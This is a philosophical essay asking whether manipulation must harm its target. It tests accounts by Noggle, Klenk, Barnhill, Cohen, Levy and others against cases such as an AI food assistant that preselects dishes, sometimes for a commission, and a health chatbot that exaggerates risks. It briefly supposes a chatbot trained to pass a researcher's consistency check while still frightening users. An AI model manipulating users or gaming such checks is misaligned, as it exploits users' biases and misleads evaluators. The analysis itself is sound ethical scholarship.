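An act can wrong someone without leaving them worse off. In a well-known example from the philosopher Arthur Ripstein, a stranger enters your house while you are out, takes a nap, and leaves everything as it was. You are no worse off and may never find out, but the stranger has still wronged you, because it was up to you to decide who sleeps in your house. Even if the stranger had also fixed a dripping tap, leaving you better off, you could still complain.

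In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, Ripstein argues that people who care about individual sovereignty should give up John Stuart Mill's harm principle, roughly the view that the state may interfere with someone only to prevent harm to others. He thinks a narrow version of the principle can't account for a familiar class of wrongs, including the nap, that most liberals would want the state to prohibit.

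Douglas (2025), in *What Does It Take to Trespass on a Person's Body?*, gives an example that is closer to benevolent manipulation because the victim gains. A well-meaning doctor injects someone, who neither consents nor notices, with an effective vaccine that has no side effects. Douglas thinks that the doctor infringes a right against bodily interference, though perhaps with enough justification to make it permissible. This has the same structure as an outweighed pro tanto wrong.

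The nap and injection examples show that an act can be wrong without causing harm, but this may not be true of influence. A house has walls, so it is usually clear whether someone has come in uninvited, but a mind has no such boundary. People change each other's beliefs and moods all day, mostly without asking, and nobody considers each remark a trespass.

Douglas faces a version of this problem even with bodies. Truthfully warning someone that a lion is on the loose significantly changes their body by raising their stress hormones, but it seems wrong to call the warning a trespass. Douglas's minimal account avoids this result by counting only touch and significant bodily changes produced by non-psychological means. But it then also excludes flashing lights at a sleeper's closed eyelids and making his foot twitch for several minutes, which does look like a trespass.

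Douglas considers broadening the account to include either changes produced by processes in the person that are insensitive to reasons or changes produced by processes that are hard to resist. If applied to choices, these two tests would give different results for the lunch default. The customer's inertia would have kept the burger in the cart just as well as the bowl, so it is insensitive to reasons, but she could easily have resisted it by swapping the dish with one tap.

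The analogy is also imperfect because the sleeper in the empty house had no permission, whereas the customer asked the assistant to find her some lunch. A better comparison might be a dog walker who has a key to the house and naps on the sofa after the walk. Whether the nap wrongs the owner depends on what the owner agreed to by handing over the key. Similarly, the customer agreed to a suggested cart, but she may or may not have agreed to one that works by exploiting her inertia.

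### From wrongness to a definition

Even if the argument from beneficial manipulation succeeds, its conclusion is about what makes manipulation wrong, not whether manipulation must be harmful by definition. Someone who accepts a harm condition can also object that the argument begs the question, because its premises refer to manipulation that benefits its target, which their definition rules out.

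The complaint is fair, but one can restate the argument without the disputed word. Some influence that exploits a bias, or impairs someone's reasoning in another way, is pro tanto wrong even though it benefits the target. A defender of the harm condition can accept this and call such influence something else, perhaps "disrespectful steering". Two further claims are needed to reach a conclusion about the definition:

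- Whatever makes this harmless influence wrong is also present in harmful manipulation, and is part of what makes that wrong too.
- A definition of manipulation should group cases by this shared feature.

Given both, harm becomes an aggravating factor. A manipulator who also costs the target money does something worse, but was already manipulating.

Sophie Gibert's work casts doubt on the shared feature. According to the encyclopedia, Gibert (2023) argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some independent right. The surgeon's trick might infringe the patient's right to control what happens to her body, while a con artist's trick infringes a right to property, so the two wrongs would have little in common. But on Gibert's view, every wrongful case must infringe a right that there is separate reason to believe in. It's hard to say which right the lunch default would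 infringe, so a follower of Gibert might conclude that it isn't wrong.

The claim about grouping depends on what the definition is for. Harm may matter a great deal to a legislator deciding what to punish, but not at all to a researcher studying how a chatbot influences people.

There is also a shorter argument for leaving harm out of the definition, which doesn't depend on whether manipulation is wrong. People call some harmless influence manipulation, as in the story of Skinner and his students. Gorin suspects that anyone who hesitates to call the doctor's influence on the depressed patient manipulation is assuming that manipulation is always wrong, and can see that the doctor did nothing wrong. Without that assumption, Gorin thinks, it is clear enough that the doctor manipulates her. So one can reject a harm condition and also deny that beneficial manipulation is always pro tanto wrong.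 But this argument relies on how people use the word, and they don't all use it the same way.

### Accounts that leave harm out

If harm doesn't define manipulation, some feature of the influence itself must. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, doesn't interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals." The lunch default leaves every option in place. Whether it perverts the customer's decision depends on what a normal decision would look like. If a normal decision means weighing up the dishes, the assistant led her to skip that step. But on an ordinary busy day she would have skipped it anyway and picked the burger, which she herself thinks is the worse choice.

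Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The customer can see the bowl in her cart, but she may not notice that she is ordering it because it was already there. If that is the influence in question, it is hidden from her unless a moment's thought would reveal it. A note saying that most people keep whatever is in the cart would probably stop the default from being manipulation on this account, even if she still kept the bowl.

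Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, objects that influence doesn't have to be hidden to be manipulative. Nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips often work on people who know what is happening to them. This seems right, and it means hidden influence is at most one kind of manipulation.

The other accounts focus on reasons or mistakes. In later work, Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, whether or not it bypasses or subverts the target's rationality. In an example from the 2014 paper, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming, which won't win her the election, so she uses polls to pick her other policies and argues for them persuasively. Suppose these policies happen to be correct. People who vote for her because of them are responding to good reasons, but she still seems to be manipulating them, since she would have argued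 for bad policies if those had been more popular.

This account can be read in two ways when applied to the lunch default. The default effect doesn't track reasons, because it works just as well when the default is reversed to the burger. But if the assistant always preselects the dish that is best for the customer, its choice of dish does track her reasons. So whether the default is manipulation on this account depends on whether the "process of influence" starts when the assistant chooses a dish or only when she sees the cart.

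Jason Hanna (2015) suggests that manipulation, or at least some types of it, is the intentional use of nonrational means that affect the target's deliberation for the worse. Like harm, "for the worse" needs a baseline. Whether the customer's deliberation got worse depends on whether we judge it by its result or by how much she thought. She got the bowl instead of the burger, which was a better result, but she probably thought less about the choice, since an empty cart would have made her look at the menu.

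Massimo Renzo (2025) gives the most careful account of this type. On his view, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons, to make them fall short. People can fall short by failing to do what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. The second possibility lets the account cover beneficial cases. The customer has a good reason to eat the bowl, which is that it's healthier, but she eats it because it was in the cart.

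Renzo's account also requires that the manipulator *aims* to make the target fall short, and it isn't obvious that the assistant does. It aims to get her to eat the bowl, and her lack of a good reason for doing so might be only a side effect. Klenk makes this objection to Noggle's 1996 account in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, and it seems to apply to Renzo's too. Renzo could reply that people intend their chosen means as well as their ends. A default works only if the customer acts from inertia, so anyone who knowingly relies on it intends her to do so. This is a good reply if the assistant's designers understood how defaults work, but it is weaker if the system discovered them by trial and error.

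In 2025, Noggle defended a new account of manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or undeserved guilt. It can also be an *akratic* choice, one that goes against the person's better judgement, as when a parent worn down by nagging buys a toy they are sure they shouldn't.

The lunch customer makes no obvious mistake. She believes nothing false, and she eats the dish she would judge better. If anything, picking the burger would have been the akratic choice. A mistake is much easier to find in the reversed default, so Noggle's account might separate the two defaults just as a harm condition does, although for a different reason. But Klenk reports that Noggle has objected to some paternalistic influence because it fails to draw attention to true facts relevant to the decision. On a stricter reading like this,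 ordering a dish because it's already in the cart might count as a mistake, in which case both defaults induce it.

Klenk has the simplest verdict on the lunch default, which is that it is manipulation. For Klenk, manipulation is a kind of negligence. Manipulators choose a method of influence because it works, and don't care whether it reveals reasons to the target. A method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to act as their reasons support *because* they recognise those reasons. Klenk's main test is whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons. The assistant fails the test because it uses the default even though the default reveals nothing about health.

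On Klenk's account, good intentions don't determine whether influence is manipulative. Klenk counts a school cafeteria manager as manipulative for arranging the food so that children eat more of the healthy dishes. A marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a medicine doesn't manipulate, even if the marketer doesn't care about the people who read it. Klenk doesn't conclude that the cafeteria manager acts wrongly, since on this account parents and lovers often manipulate their children or each other without doing anything wrong.

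Klenk's test also suits AI systems better than most tests do, because researchers can try to run it. Klenk suggests using causal models to find out whether an influencer's choice of method depends on whether the method reveals reasons. For the food assistant, a researcher could vary whether honest explanations or silent defaults sell more bowls. If the assistant switches to whichever sells more, that is evidence of negligence in Klenk's sense.

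### When both dishes are equally good

The two equal dishes divide these accounts more sharply, because the customer can't choose wrongly between the chickpea curry and the spinach.

Taking whichever curry is closer is a sensible way to break a tie, so it is hard to see what her mistake would be on Noggle's account, how she falls short of her reasons in Renzo's sense, or how her deliberation is any worse in Hanna's. The assistant might therefore not count as manipulative on any of the three accounts, even though it determined what she ate and did so for someone else's benefit.

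For Klenk, the chickpeas are as clear a case of manipulation as the lentils. The assistant even had a reason it could have revealed. It could have told her that the restaurant had too many chickpeas and would be grateful if she took that curry, and she might well have agreed. For Gorin, this could be a clearer case than the lunch default, because the assistant's choice of dish has nothing to do with her reasons and so fails to track them on either reading. (One could object that when her reasons are tied, there is nothing to track.) Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would presumably give the same verdict on both cases, because the quality of the dish doesn't affect how well the influence is hidden.

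Renzo's explanation of why manipulation is *wrong* fits the curries better than Renzo's definition does. Renzo thinks manipulators use a person's own capacity for making decisions to serve the manipulators' ends. The restaurant does more or less this to get rid of its chickpeas. When a manipulator is trying to help, Renzo says, the manipulator's end is for the target to reach their own goal, and the manipulator still imposes that end on them. This would also cover the lunch default.

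Leaving harm out of the definition doesn't settle whether harmless influence counts as manipulation. Hanna, Renzo and Noggle still require something to go wrong in the target's thinking, which doesn't always happen when an assistant exploits someone's inertia. Gorin and Klenk focus mainly on the influencer, which makes it easier to count harmless influence as manipulation.

A definition of manipulation based on reasons also has to specify which reasons count. The encyclopedia lists objective, subjective, moral and prudential reasons, among others. If only the reasons the customer has in mind at lunchtime count, her hunger and fondness for burgers may outweigh her health, and then it is the lunch default that leads her away from her reasons.

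### What counts as bypassing reason

Many people define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason. This definition covers too little if one reads it strictly and too much if one reads it loosely.

Strictly, influence bypasses the target's rational capacities only if they play no part in it. Subliminal advertising would qualify if it worked as well as people imagine. So would a case Gorin borrows from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a dean hires psychologists to brainwash a professor into working harder. But this almost never happens in ordinary life. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip or emotional blackmail has thought about what to do. Gorin adds the example of a politician who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to attract religious voters. This works only because the voters reason about what kind of person would quote Scripture. The lunch default probably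 doesn't qualify either, since the customer reads the order and decides to confirm it.

Taken loosely, bypassing means any nonrational influence on a decision. This covers the guilt trip and the default, but also much that few people would call manipulation. It would include graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which work on smokers who already know the facts, and appeals to the Golden Rule, which invite people to imagine being on the receiving end. Wearing a suit to a job interview would count too. Kenton and colleagues could accept such a broad definition for testing language models, but it is less acceptable in an account of what manipulation is.

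Smoking warnings and smart clothes don't usually hurt anyone, but a harm condition gives the wrong explanation of why they aren't manipulative. If the candidate gets the job and turns out to be terrible at it, the employer is worse off for having been impressed by the suit. Loose bypassing plus a harm condition would then imply that the candidate manipulated the employer, while an equally well-dressed candidate who was good at the job did not. Yet both candidates influenced the employer in the same way, so either both were manipulative or neither was.

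One reply is that emotions can be part of reasoning. Fear of lung cancer is an appropriate response to a real danger, so a picture that produces this fear engages a smoker's reason. The encyclopedia objects that this only raises the question of which emotional appeals are manipulative, which is close to the question that the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to answer.

Douglas suggests checking whether a process is sensitive to reasons by asking what would have happened if the person had known that the reason was absent. If the man who heard about the lion had known that it was a tame cub, his stress hormones probably wouldn't have spiked, or not as much. A smoker's fear would probably fade if she learned that the diseased lungs in the picture belonged to a miner who never smoked. But the lunch customer would have confirmed the cart whether or not the dish in it was good for her. By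 this test, the warning engages people's reason and the default doesn't. Douglas treats such comparisons as evidence, not as a definition, and their results are a matter of degree, because a picture can also frighten people far more than the danger justifies.

Klenk replies instead that pictures and displays of emotion can reveal reasons. On his view, a health ministry doesn't manipulate smokers if it chooses a picture because it helps them appreciate the danger, but it does if it would have used any picture that reduced sales. His view avoids counting all warnings as manipulative, but it implies that two ministries could print the same picture and only one would be manipulating smokers, who couldn't tell which from the packet.

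Clothes are a harder case than warnings. Perhaps a suit gives the interviewer a small reason to favour the candidate, since it shows that the candidate knows what the job expects. But Douglas describes a perfume that makes a man attracted to the woman wearing it, though it doesn't smell pleasant, reveal her good taste or draw on any other reason he has to like her. His response is insensitive to reasons, yet it is implausible that she trespasses on his body by wearing the perfume. Someone who defines manipulation by insensitivity to reasons must similarly either accept that she manipulates him or add another condition.

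That condition might be a lack of respect. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) proposes defining manipulation as influence that doesn't respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice, while allowing that no single definition covers every case. This definition has no harm clause, and it could exclude the suit, because interviewers expect candidates to dress up and can allow for it. But it is difficult to explain respect without simply meaning "influence that doesn't wrong anyone", which would bring back the kind of moralised definition that Wood objects to.

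The remaining option is to accept the loose reading and call wearing the suit an innocent form of manipulation. This broad use of the word is coherent, but it doesn't explain why the surgeon's trick is pro tanto wrong and wearing a suit isn't. Harm can't explain the difference, because the patient recovered and the employer hired someone good.

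## Definitions that look to the target's interests or the influencer's sincerity

A definition can give the target's interests a role without requiring harm. The philosopher Anne Barnhill proposed such a definition in 2014, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it. She defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the ideals for them, in ways that are "typically not in her self-interest" or are probably not in her self-interest in the circumstances. For example, an ideal belief is true, and ideal fear is in proportion to the danger.

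The part about ideals is a mechanism condition. The part about self-interest resembles a harm condition but is weaker, mainly because of the word "typically".

### Barnhill's self-interest clause

The clause matters when influence makes someone a little irrational in a way that helps them. Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, discusses one of Barnhill's examples. A president's adviser thinks re-election would be good for him, but he isn't trying hard enough to win. She knows that he went to Yale and can't stand Princeton graduates, so she reminds him that his opponent is one. The malice this provokes is not an ideal emotion, but here it serves his interests, and Barnhill doesn't think the adviser manipulates him. A definition that mentioned only ideals would seem to count her influence as manipulation.

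Dunstan thinks Barnhill's verdict doesn't require the self-interest clause, because the adviser may find the rivalry childish and still consider it appropriate for the president. Dunstan then changes the story so that the opponent went somewhere else and the adviser lies about it. The lie motivates the president just as well and is just as good for him, but she has clearly manipulated him. Dunstan concludes that self-interest doesn't belong in the definition.

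This is a good objection to a plain harm condition, but it doesn't refute Barnhill's clause. Dunstan and Klenk both take the clause to require that the influence go against the target's self-interest, which leaves out the word "typically". The clause has two alternatives, and meeting either is enough. False beliefs about an opponent are not usually good for a politician, so the adviser's lie probably meets the first alternative even though it helped in this case.

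The Living Library's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* describes the norm against manipulation, on welfarist grounds, as a kind of heuristic that generally works well but can lead to serious errors when the manipulator is well informed and really cares about the other person's welfare. The word "typically" builds a similar, sensible generalisation into the definition, so a helpful lie counts as manipulation because lies are usually bad for the people who believe them. This classification need not be an error if "manipulation" doesn't already imply wrongdoing.

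But every influence belongs to many types. The adviser reminded the president of a fact about his opponent, which is usually harmless. She also stirred up his malice, and malice is usually bad for people. If malice is the relevant way of falling short, Barnhill's own example seems to count as manipulation after all. One could avoid this by describing the malice more narrowly, as a rivalry that gets a candidate to campaign harder, but the definition doesn't specify how narrow the description should be.

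The lunch default has the same problem. The bowl is probably in the customer's interest, so the default doesn't meet the alternative about the present context. Whether it meets the "typically" alternative depends on which type of case it is counted under. Suppose that of every 100 carts that food apps prefill, 80 contain whatever earns the app most and leave the customer worse off, while 20 contain whatever is best for the customer. The default meets the clause if the type is all prefilled carts, even though this customer benefits, but not if the type is carts prefilled by assistants that aim at the customer's health. A developer would prefer the narrower type, just as it would prefer a lax baseline for measuring harm.

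The default might also not count as manipulation for reasons unrelated to self-interest. The customer makes no obvious mistake, so it isn't clear that she falls short of any ideal. Barnhill also distinguishes changing someone's attitudes directly from changing them by changing her situation. Putting a bowl in a cart looks more like changing the situation, so it may not be "direct" influence.

With the two equal dishes, the result depends on what "not in her self-interest" means. In ordinary English the phrase usually means "against her interest", which the chickpea curry isn't. Read literally, it also covers anything that fails to serve her interest, including welfare-neutral influence. A plain harm condition excludes welfare-neutral influence on any reading.

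Self-interest can also differ from considered utility. Someone who gives money to famine relief after an exaggerated appeal may judge, on reflection, that she spent it well. By that standard the appeal didn't harm her. But giving the money away was arguably not in her self-interest, so Barnhill's definition could count the appeal as manipulation.

Klenk has a different objection to the self-interest clause, based on a politician much like Gorin's candidate, who wins votes with good arguments for a cause she doesn't care about. Klenk counts this as manipulation, although the outcome may be just what the voters have reason to want. The case is a problem for Barnhill, but only partly because of the self-interest clause. The voters also didn't fall short of the ideals for belief, since they accepted good arguments for a true conclusion.

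Unlike a harm condition, Barnhill's clause can count a helpful use of a technique as manipulation if the technique usually hurts people. But applying the clause requires knowing how the technique usually turns out, not just what happened to one customer, and deciding what counts as the same technique.

### The sincere paternalist

It also matters whose ideals a definition uses. A doctor and a patient may disagree about how frightened the patient should be, and so about whether the doctor made the patient too frightened. According to the encyclopedia, Barnhill thinks people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point. Noggle's definition in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), which Barnhill's closely resembles, uses the influencer's ideals.

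Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person believes there is most reason to do. Emotions should be appropriate and draw attention to things in proportion to their importance. On this view, an influencer acts manipulatively when they try to move someone's levers away from the settings that the *influencer* thinks are ideal for that person.

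Noggle gives two reasons for using the influencer's view of what is ideal. The first is the parallel with lying, since someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is wrong but isn't lying. The second, practical reason is that there is little point in telling people not to manipulate if they can't tell when they are doing it, and they can be surest of their own view of what is ideal.

So the same technique can be manipulative or not, depending on which way the influencer means to move the levers. Suppose a doctor describes lung cancer in horrible detail to a smoker because she thinks he is much less afraid than he should be. On Noggle's account, she is engaged in "non-rational counselling" rather than manipulation. But if she thinks the fear she is trying to cause is out of all proportion to his risk, she is manipulating him, even if her only motive is to save his life.

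The smoker may quit and live longer in either case, so a harm condition can't distinguish the two doctors. In Dunstan's cruder example, someone persuades a friend who loves conspiracy theories that nicotine is a government drug for making people receptive to mind control. The friend quits smoking and his health presumably improves, but on Noggle's account this is still manipulation.

Noggle explicitly allows for benevolent manipulation. In a footnote, Noggle describes someone who induces a less-than-ideal state in the target to bring them to an ideal one, which may be the only way to get them there. Whether this is permissible depends partly on how important the final state is and how bad the intermediate one is.

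On this account, the lunch default probably isn't manipulation if its designer is sincere, because the customer herself would judge the bowl better and the designer wants her order to match that judgement. A designer who agrees that the bowl is better for her but preselects the burger for the commission is much more likely to be manipulating her. A designer who sincerely believes that lunch should be fun, and preselects the burger for that reason, isn't manipulating anyone, even though the customer gets the same worse meal.

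That last result is hard to accept when the stakes are higher. Jason Hanna imagines a cult leader who recruits people with the usual high-pressure methods and sincerely believes that these methods help recruits see the truth. Hanna thinks the leader is manipulating them despite his sincerity, and proposes using objective standards instead of the influencer's. Those standards would count the cult leader as manipulative, but applying them requires deciding how much fear or devotion is objectively appropriate, and Noggle doubts that there is always an answer.

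Dunstan defends the influencer's standard by arguing that some techniques can't be sincere. In "love bombing", for example, cult members overwhelm a newcomer with exaggerated affection. They know it is exaggerated, so they knowingly mislead the newcomer, whatever they believe about salvation. This reply works for most cults, but not for a leader who really adores every recruit.

Noggle would accept that such a leader isn't a manipulator. In the paper's example, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear doesn't manipulate his audience, but what he does might be even worse than manipulation by someone who only pretends to be racist. Saying that such influence isn't manipulation therefore doesn't excuse it. But the classification would matter for a rule that prohibited only manipulation, because sincere people could do serious damage without breaking it.

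### What an AI system takes to be warranted

Noggle says that to find out whether Smith manipulated Jones into getting angry, one has to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. These facts are hard to establish about a stranger, and it isn't clear that there are such facts about an AI system.

A health chatbot might tell a user to get a mole checked, in terms that would terrify most people. A researcher could ask the same model, in a separate conversation, how worried someone with such a mole should be. If it answers "slightly", the message to the user looks like knowing exaggeration. This is some evidence, but the model might answer differently if the researcher rephrased the question, and its answer may be unrelated to how it produced the original message. The company could also train the model to give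 the alarming estimate every time, so that it would pass the researcher's test but terrify the user just as much.

Using the developer's view instead is also a problem, because the developer may never have thought about moles and may have told the chatbot only to get more people to book appointments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to handle such cases. One can drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, deny that these systems manipulate, or say that they manipulate only in a looser sense. One can also blame the designer for not taking enough care to prevent manipulative methods.

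Dunstan's own revision of Noggle's account covers careless influence. It counts intentional influence as manipulation unless the influencer intends that the target *not* fall short of the ideals. This works well for people who will say anything to get their way. But if an AI system can influence people intentionally without having any intentions about ideals, even its honest weather forecasts would be manipulative. If it can't influence anyone intentionally, nothing it does would count as manipulation.

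One advantage of a harm condition is that researchers can find out whether users lost sleep or paid for pointless appointments without first deciding what the chatbot believes. However, they would still miss a chatbot that exaggerates and benefits its users.

### Manipulation as a cluster concept

Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, treats manipulation as a *cluster concept*, which has a list of criteria but none that every case must meet. The more criteria a case meets, the more typical it is. Cohen's ten criteria include exploiting a psychological vulnerability, bypassing or subverting rational control, lack of transparency, the effect on the target, and whether the influencer acts for their own sake. Influence can therefore be manipulative without harming the target, though harm can make it a more typical case.

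On this view the lunch default is a mild or borderline case of manipulation. It exploits inertia and isn't fully transparent, but it is good for the customer and is meant to be. Cohen's criteria also include the target having little reason to expect the influence, but someone who texts a food assistant expects suggestions. If the assistant preselects the burger to earn a commission, it becomes a more typical case, because the customer is worse off and the influence serves someone else.

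Cohen also counts some welfare-neutral influence as manipulation. In one example, Gabby is indifferent between two options, A and D, and Daphne would benefit from D. Daphne leads her to D through B and C, giving reasonable arguments at each step but never revealing the plan. Cohen thinks Daphne manipulates Gabby, even though Gabby makes no mistake and is happy with D. The case of the two equal dishes is similar, except that the assistant gives no arguments.

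In one benevolent example, Michael gives Rachel excellent advice to enrol in a master's programme. He plans to enrol in one too, and he knows that Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he hides his enthusiasm to keep her from guessing his plans and rejecting the advice. Cohen considers this manipulation, even though Michael gives a good reason and wants only what is good for her. It probably isn't manipulation on Noggle's 1996 account, since Michael is trying to prevent an irrational reaction.

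Cohen objects that Noggle focuses on the state of mind that influence produces and considers too little how the influence produces it. Noggle says that a psychologist who conditions a patient to want what the patient already believes is worth wanting is doing therapy rather than manipulation. Cohen replies that it can be both. On Freud's view of psychoanalysis, the therapist covertly encourages the patient to transfer childhood feelings of love onto the therapist, which helps uncover what the patient is hiding. Cohen thinks this is plainly manipulative, even if the patient gets better.

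None of this implies that Michael or the therapist did anything wrong. According to the encyclopedia, Cohen holds that manipulation isn't typically bad, and that it seems bad because the most extreme examples are. *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (Cohen 2025) adds that manipulation needn't be disrespectful, and that people often need to manipulate each other in order to be polite or to protect each other's privacy.

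Cohen's account handles benevolent and welfare-neutral cases much more naturally than a harm condition does, but it is harder to apply. A harm condition gives a definite answer once someone has chosen a baseline and measured the outcomes. Cohen's account allows for degrees of manipulation without a sharp boundary, and relies on people to perceive which combinations of criteria amount to manipulation. The two annotators in the experiment by Shen and colleagues often disagreed, which suggests that people may not perceive the same thing.

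The encyclopedia also objects that people who call an influence manipulation are usually criticising it. A morally neutral concept leaves out that part of the meaning and doesn't explain why the wrongful cases are wrong. Cohen can accept this, since on that view the label isn't meant to provide the explanation. Someone who objects to the lunch default has to say what is wrong with it, such as the use of the customer's inertia or the silence about health. Barnhill similarly argued in 2022 that, for many purposes in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that made someone complain of manipulation and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem.

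## Paternalistic nudges and exploited biases

Someone who objects to the lunch default will probably say that the assistant uses the customer's inertia without giving her any reason to eat the bowl. This objection fits some nudges better than others, because a nudge can bypass reasoning, inform it, or offset a bias that would have led the person to choose badly.

### How defaults, frames and positions change choices

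A default can work in at least two ways. When the customer opens her cart, keeping the bowl takes one tap, while replacing it means reading the menu and comparing dishes. If she doesn't expect to gain much from that, she keeps the bowl. This inertia bypasses her reasoning about food, though perhaps not her reasoning about how to spend her lunch break. She may also take the preselected dish as a suggestion, assuming that the app had some reason to pick it. The default then informs her, or misinforms her if the app picked the dish for a commission.

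A frame changes which aspect of the facts a person thinks about first. A patient whose surgeon says "90% survival" imagines recovering, and one whose surgeon says "10% fatality" imagines dying. Patients have this reaction before they work out the other figure, and many never work it out. Still, the surgeon has withheld nothing, because each figure implies the other.

Other frames do leave something out. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who introduced the idea of nudges with the economist Richard Thaler, gives an example in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*. Officials warn people that their chance of dying from heart disease will triple unless they act. Their chance is 1 in 100,000, so it would rise to 3 in 100,000. The warning is accurate, but it omits the starting risk, so people can't tell from it whether the danger is worth worrying about.

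The position of an option affects choice by directing attention. A hungry person looks at the shelf at eye level, finds a sandwich that is good enough and stops looking. She judges the sandwich by her own standards but never considers the salads near the floor. The effect grows with the number of options. Mills (2024) cites an estimate that Facebook's News Feed algorithm picks about 300 posts a day for each user out of some 1,500. Users could look for the other 1,200, but few will.

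Making something more noticeable can also improve reasoning. The fuel economy label on new cars in the United States shows how much more or less a car will cost in fuel over five years than an average one. Fuel costs are relevant to the purchase but easy to neglect in a showroom.

### Using one bias against another

Many paternalistic nudges target *present bias*, the tendency to give future costs and benefits too little weight. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) cites a study by Gillingham and colleagues in which car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as only 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price, even after ordinary discounting. Suppose a buyer gives future savings 30% of their proper weight, and an efficient car costs $800 more than the ordinary one but will save her $2,500 in fuel. She values the saving at only $750, so she turns the car down and ends up $1,700 worse off.

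A label that shows the five-year saving might get her to weigh it properly. The dealer could instead use *loss aversion*, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, by telling her she will lose $2,500 if she buys the ordinary car. If this doubles the weight she gives the money, the $2,500 feels like $1,500 and she buys the efficient car. She has made the choice an unbiased buyer would make, but only because two biases offset each other. The dealer exploited one of them, which satisfies many mechanism conditions, but she is better off, so a harm condition isn't met.

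This method is riskier than the label because it can harm a customer whom the label would not. Suppose another customer has no present bias but drives so little that the efficient car would save him only $700. He is right not to pay $800 for it. After the dealer's warning, the $700 feels like $1,400, so he buys the car and loses $100.

### The unavoidability argument

Defenders of nudging often point out that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and a surgeon who gives both the survival and fatality rates still has to give one first. Some conclude that choosing the arrangement deliberately isn't manipulation.

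The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. A rival for the same job is also on board, and Jones uses the jostling to bump him out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse Jones. Likewise, the fact that irrelevant features of a menu will influence people anyway doesn't by itself justify using those features on purpose.

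I find no flaw in this as a reply to the general argument, but Jones harms his rival, and a healthy shelf harms nobody.

Suppose instead that the other passenger has fallen asleep at his own stop, and Jones uses the lurch of the train to tip him onto the platform. The passenger is better off than if he had kept sleeping, but Jones could have woken him and told him where he was. The train's jostling still doesn't justify the shove. If anything does, it is the benefit to the passenger and the lack of time for a better method.

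Sunstein applies a version of the unavoidability argument to defaults. Inertia keeps people out of a pension plan if they have to opt in and keeps them in it if they have to opt out, so an official can't avoid the effect of inertia by choosing the other rule. The argument works well for pensions, where doing nothing has a lasting result under either rule, but less well for lunch. A customer with an empty cart will look at the menu because doing nothing means going hungry, but she doesn't need to look if the bowl is already in the cart.

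The story about Jones does not refute a more modest claim. Sunstein argues in *Nudging and Choice Architecture* that objecting to nudging as such is pointless, since even the weather nudges people, but that objecting to particular nudges is reasonable.

### Open options and people's own judgement

Another defence is that nudges leave every option open. The lunch customer can swap the bowl for a burger with one tap. Swapping is easy once she thinks of it, but we can infer little from that about whether she will think of it. De Marco and Douglas (2023) conclude that how easily people can resist a nudge is at best weakly connected to how transparent the nudge is.

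Sunstein replies that people reject defaults they strongly dislike. That is reassuring for a vegetarian who finds a burger in her cart, but less so for someone who would be fairly happy with either dish. In *Brave New World?*, he accepts that automatic enrolment in a plan might harm people who would do better outside it but stay in through inertia.

Thaler and Sunstein also require that a paternalistic nudge make people better off *as judged by themselves*. This is close to considered utility, and it rules out a nudge that serves only the designer's idea of a good life. The difficulty is finding out what people would judge, because a nudge can change behaviour in the intended direction and still leave many of them worse off. Sunstein gives three examples:

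- Calorie labels seem to affect people without self-control problems more than people who have them. The labels may make those who most need help feel ashamed without changing what they eat.
- Reports on home energy use save people money on average, but some people would pay not to receive them.
- Graphic warnings on sugary drinks reduce consumption mainly among people who don't have self-control problems. The average person in a large sample would pay about $1 to avoid seeing them.

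These are outcome harms, and a study that recorded only calories or kilowatt-hours would miss them.

### Levy's argument that nudges give reasons

Critics and defenders of nudging often agree that it bypasses reasoning. A post on the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics blog contrasts two ways of getting a friend to save more for retirement. One is to work through the effects of compound interest with her. The other is to change the default on her pension form, which, according to the post, bypasses her reason.

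The philosopher Neil Levy rejects this contrast. Levy (2019), in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A mental process counts as reasoning if its function is to respond appropriately to reasons, even if it is fast and unconscious.
2. People tend to treat an option that someone has preselected, put first or framed favourably as one that this person recommends.
3. A recommendation is evidence, and it is rational to give it some weight.
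4. So a nudge that works as a recommendation addresses people's reasoning and doesn't bypass it.

One of Levy's examples is an experiment with lung specialists. Of those given only a description of a patient, 54% ordered a CT scan. Others read that a colleague had already ordered the scan but it hadn't been done yet, and 71% of them let it go ahead. The researchers saw this as a bias. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about whether the patient needs a scan.

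People also rely more on defaults when they are tired or distracted. Levy thinks this can be sensible, even though it looks like laziness, because someone who can't think a question through has more reason to rely on advice. In Levy's view, a bad default threatens autonomy in the way a lie does, by giving people bad reasons.

On Levy's view, the lunch default is good advice and the reversed default is bad advice. With the two equal dishes, the cart seems to recommend the chickpeas although the customer has no reason to prefer them. Levy's view therefore separates the two lunch defaults much as a harm condition does, but based on the quality of the advice rather than the quality of the lunch.

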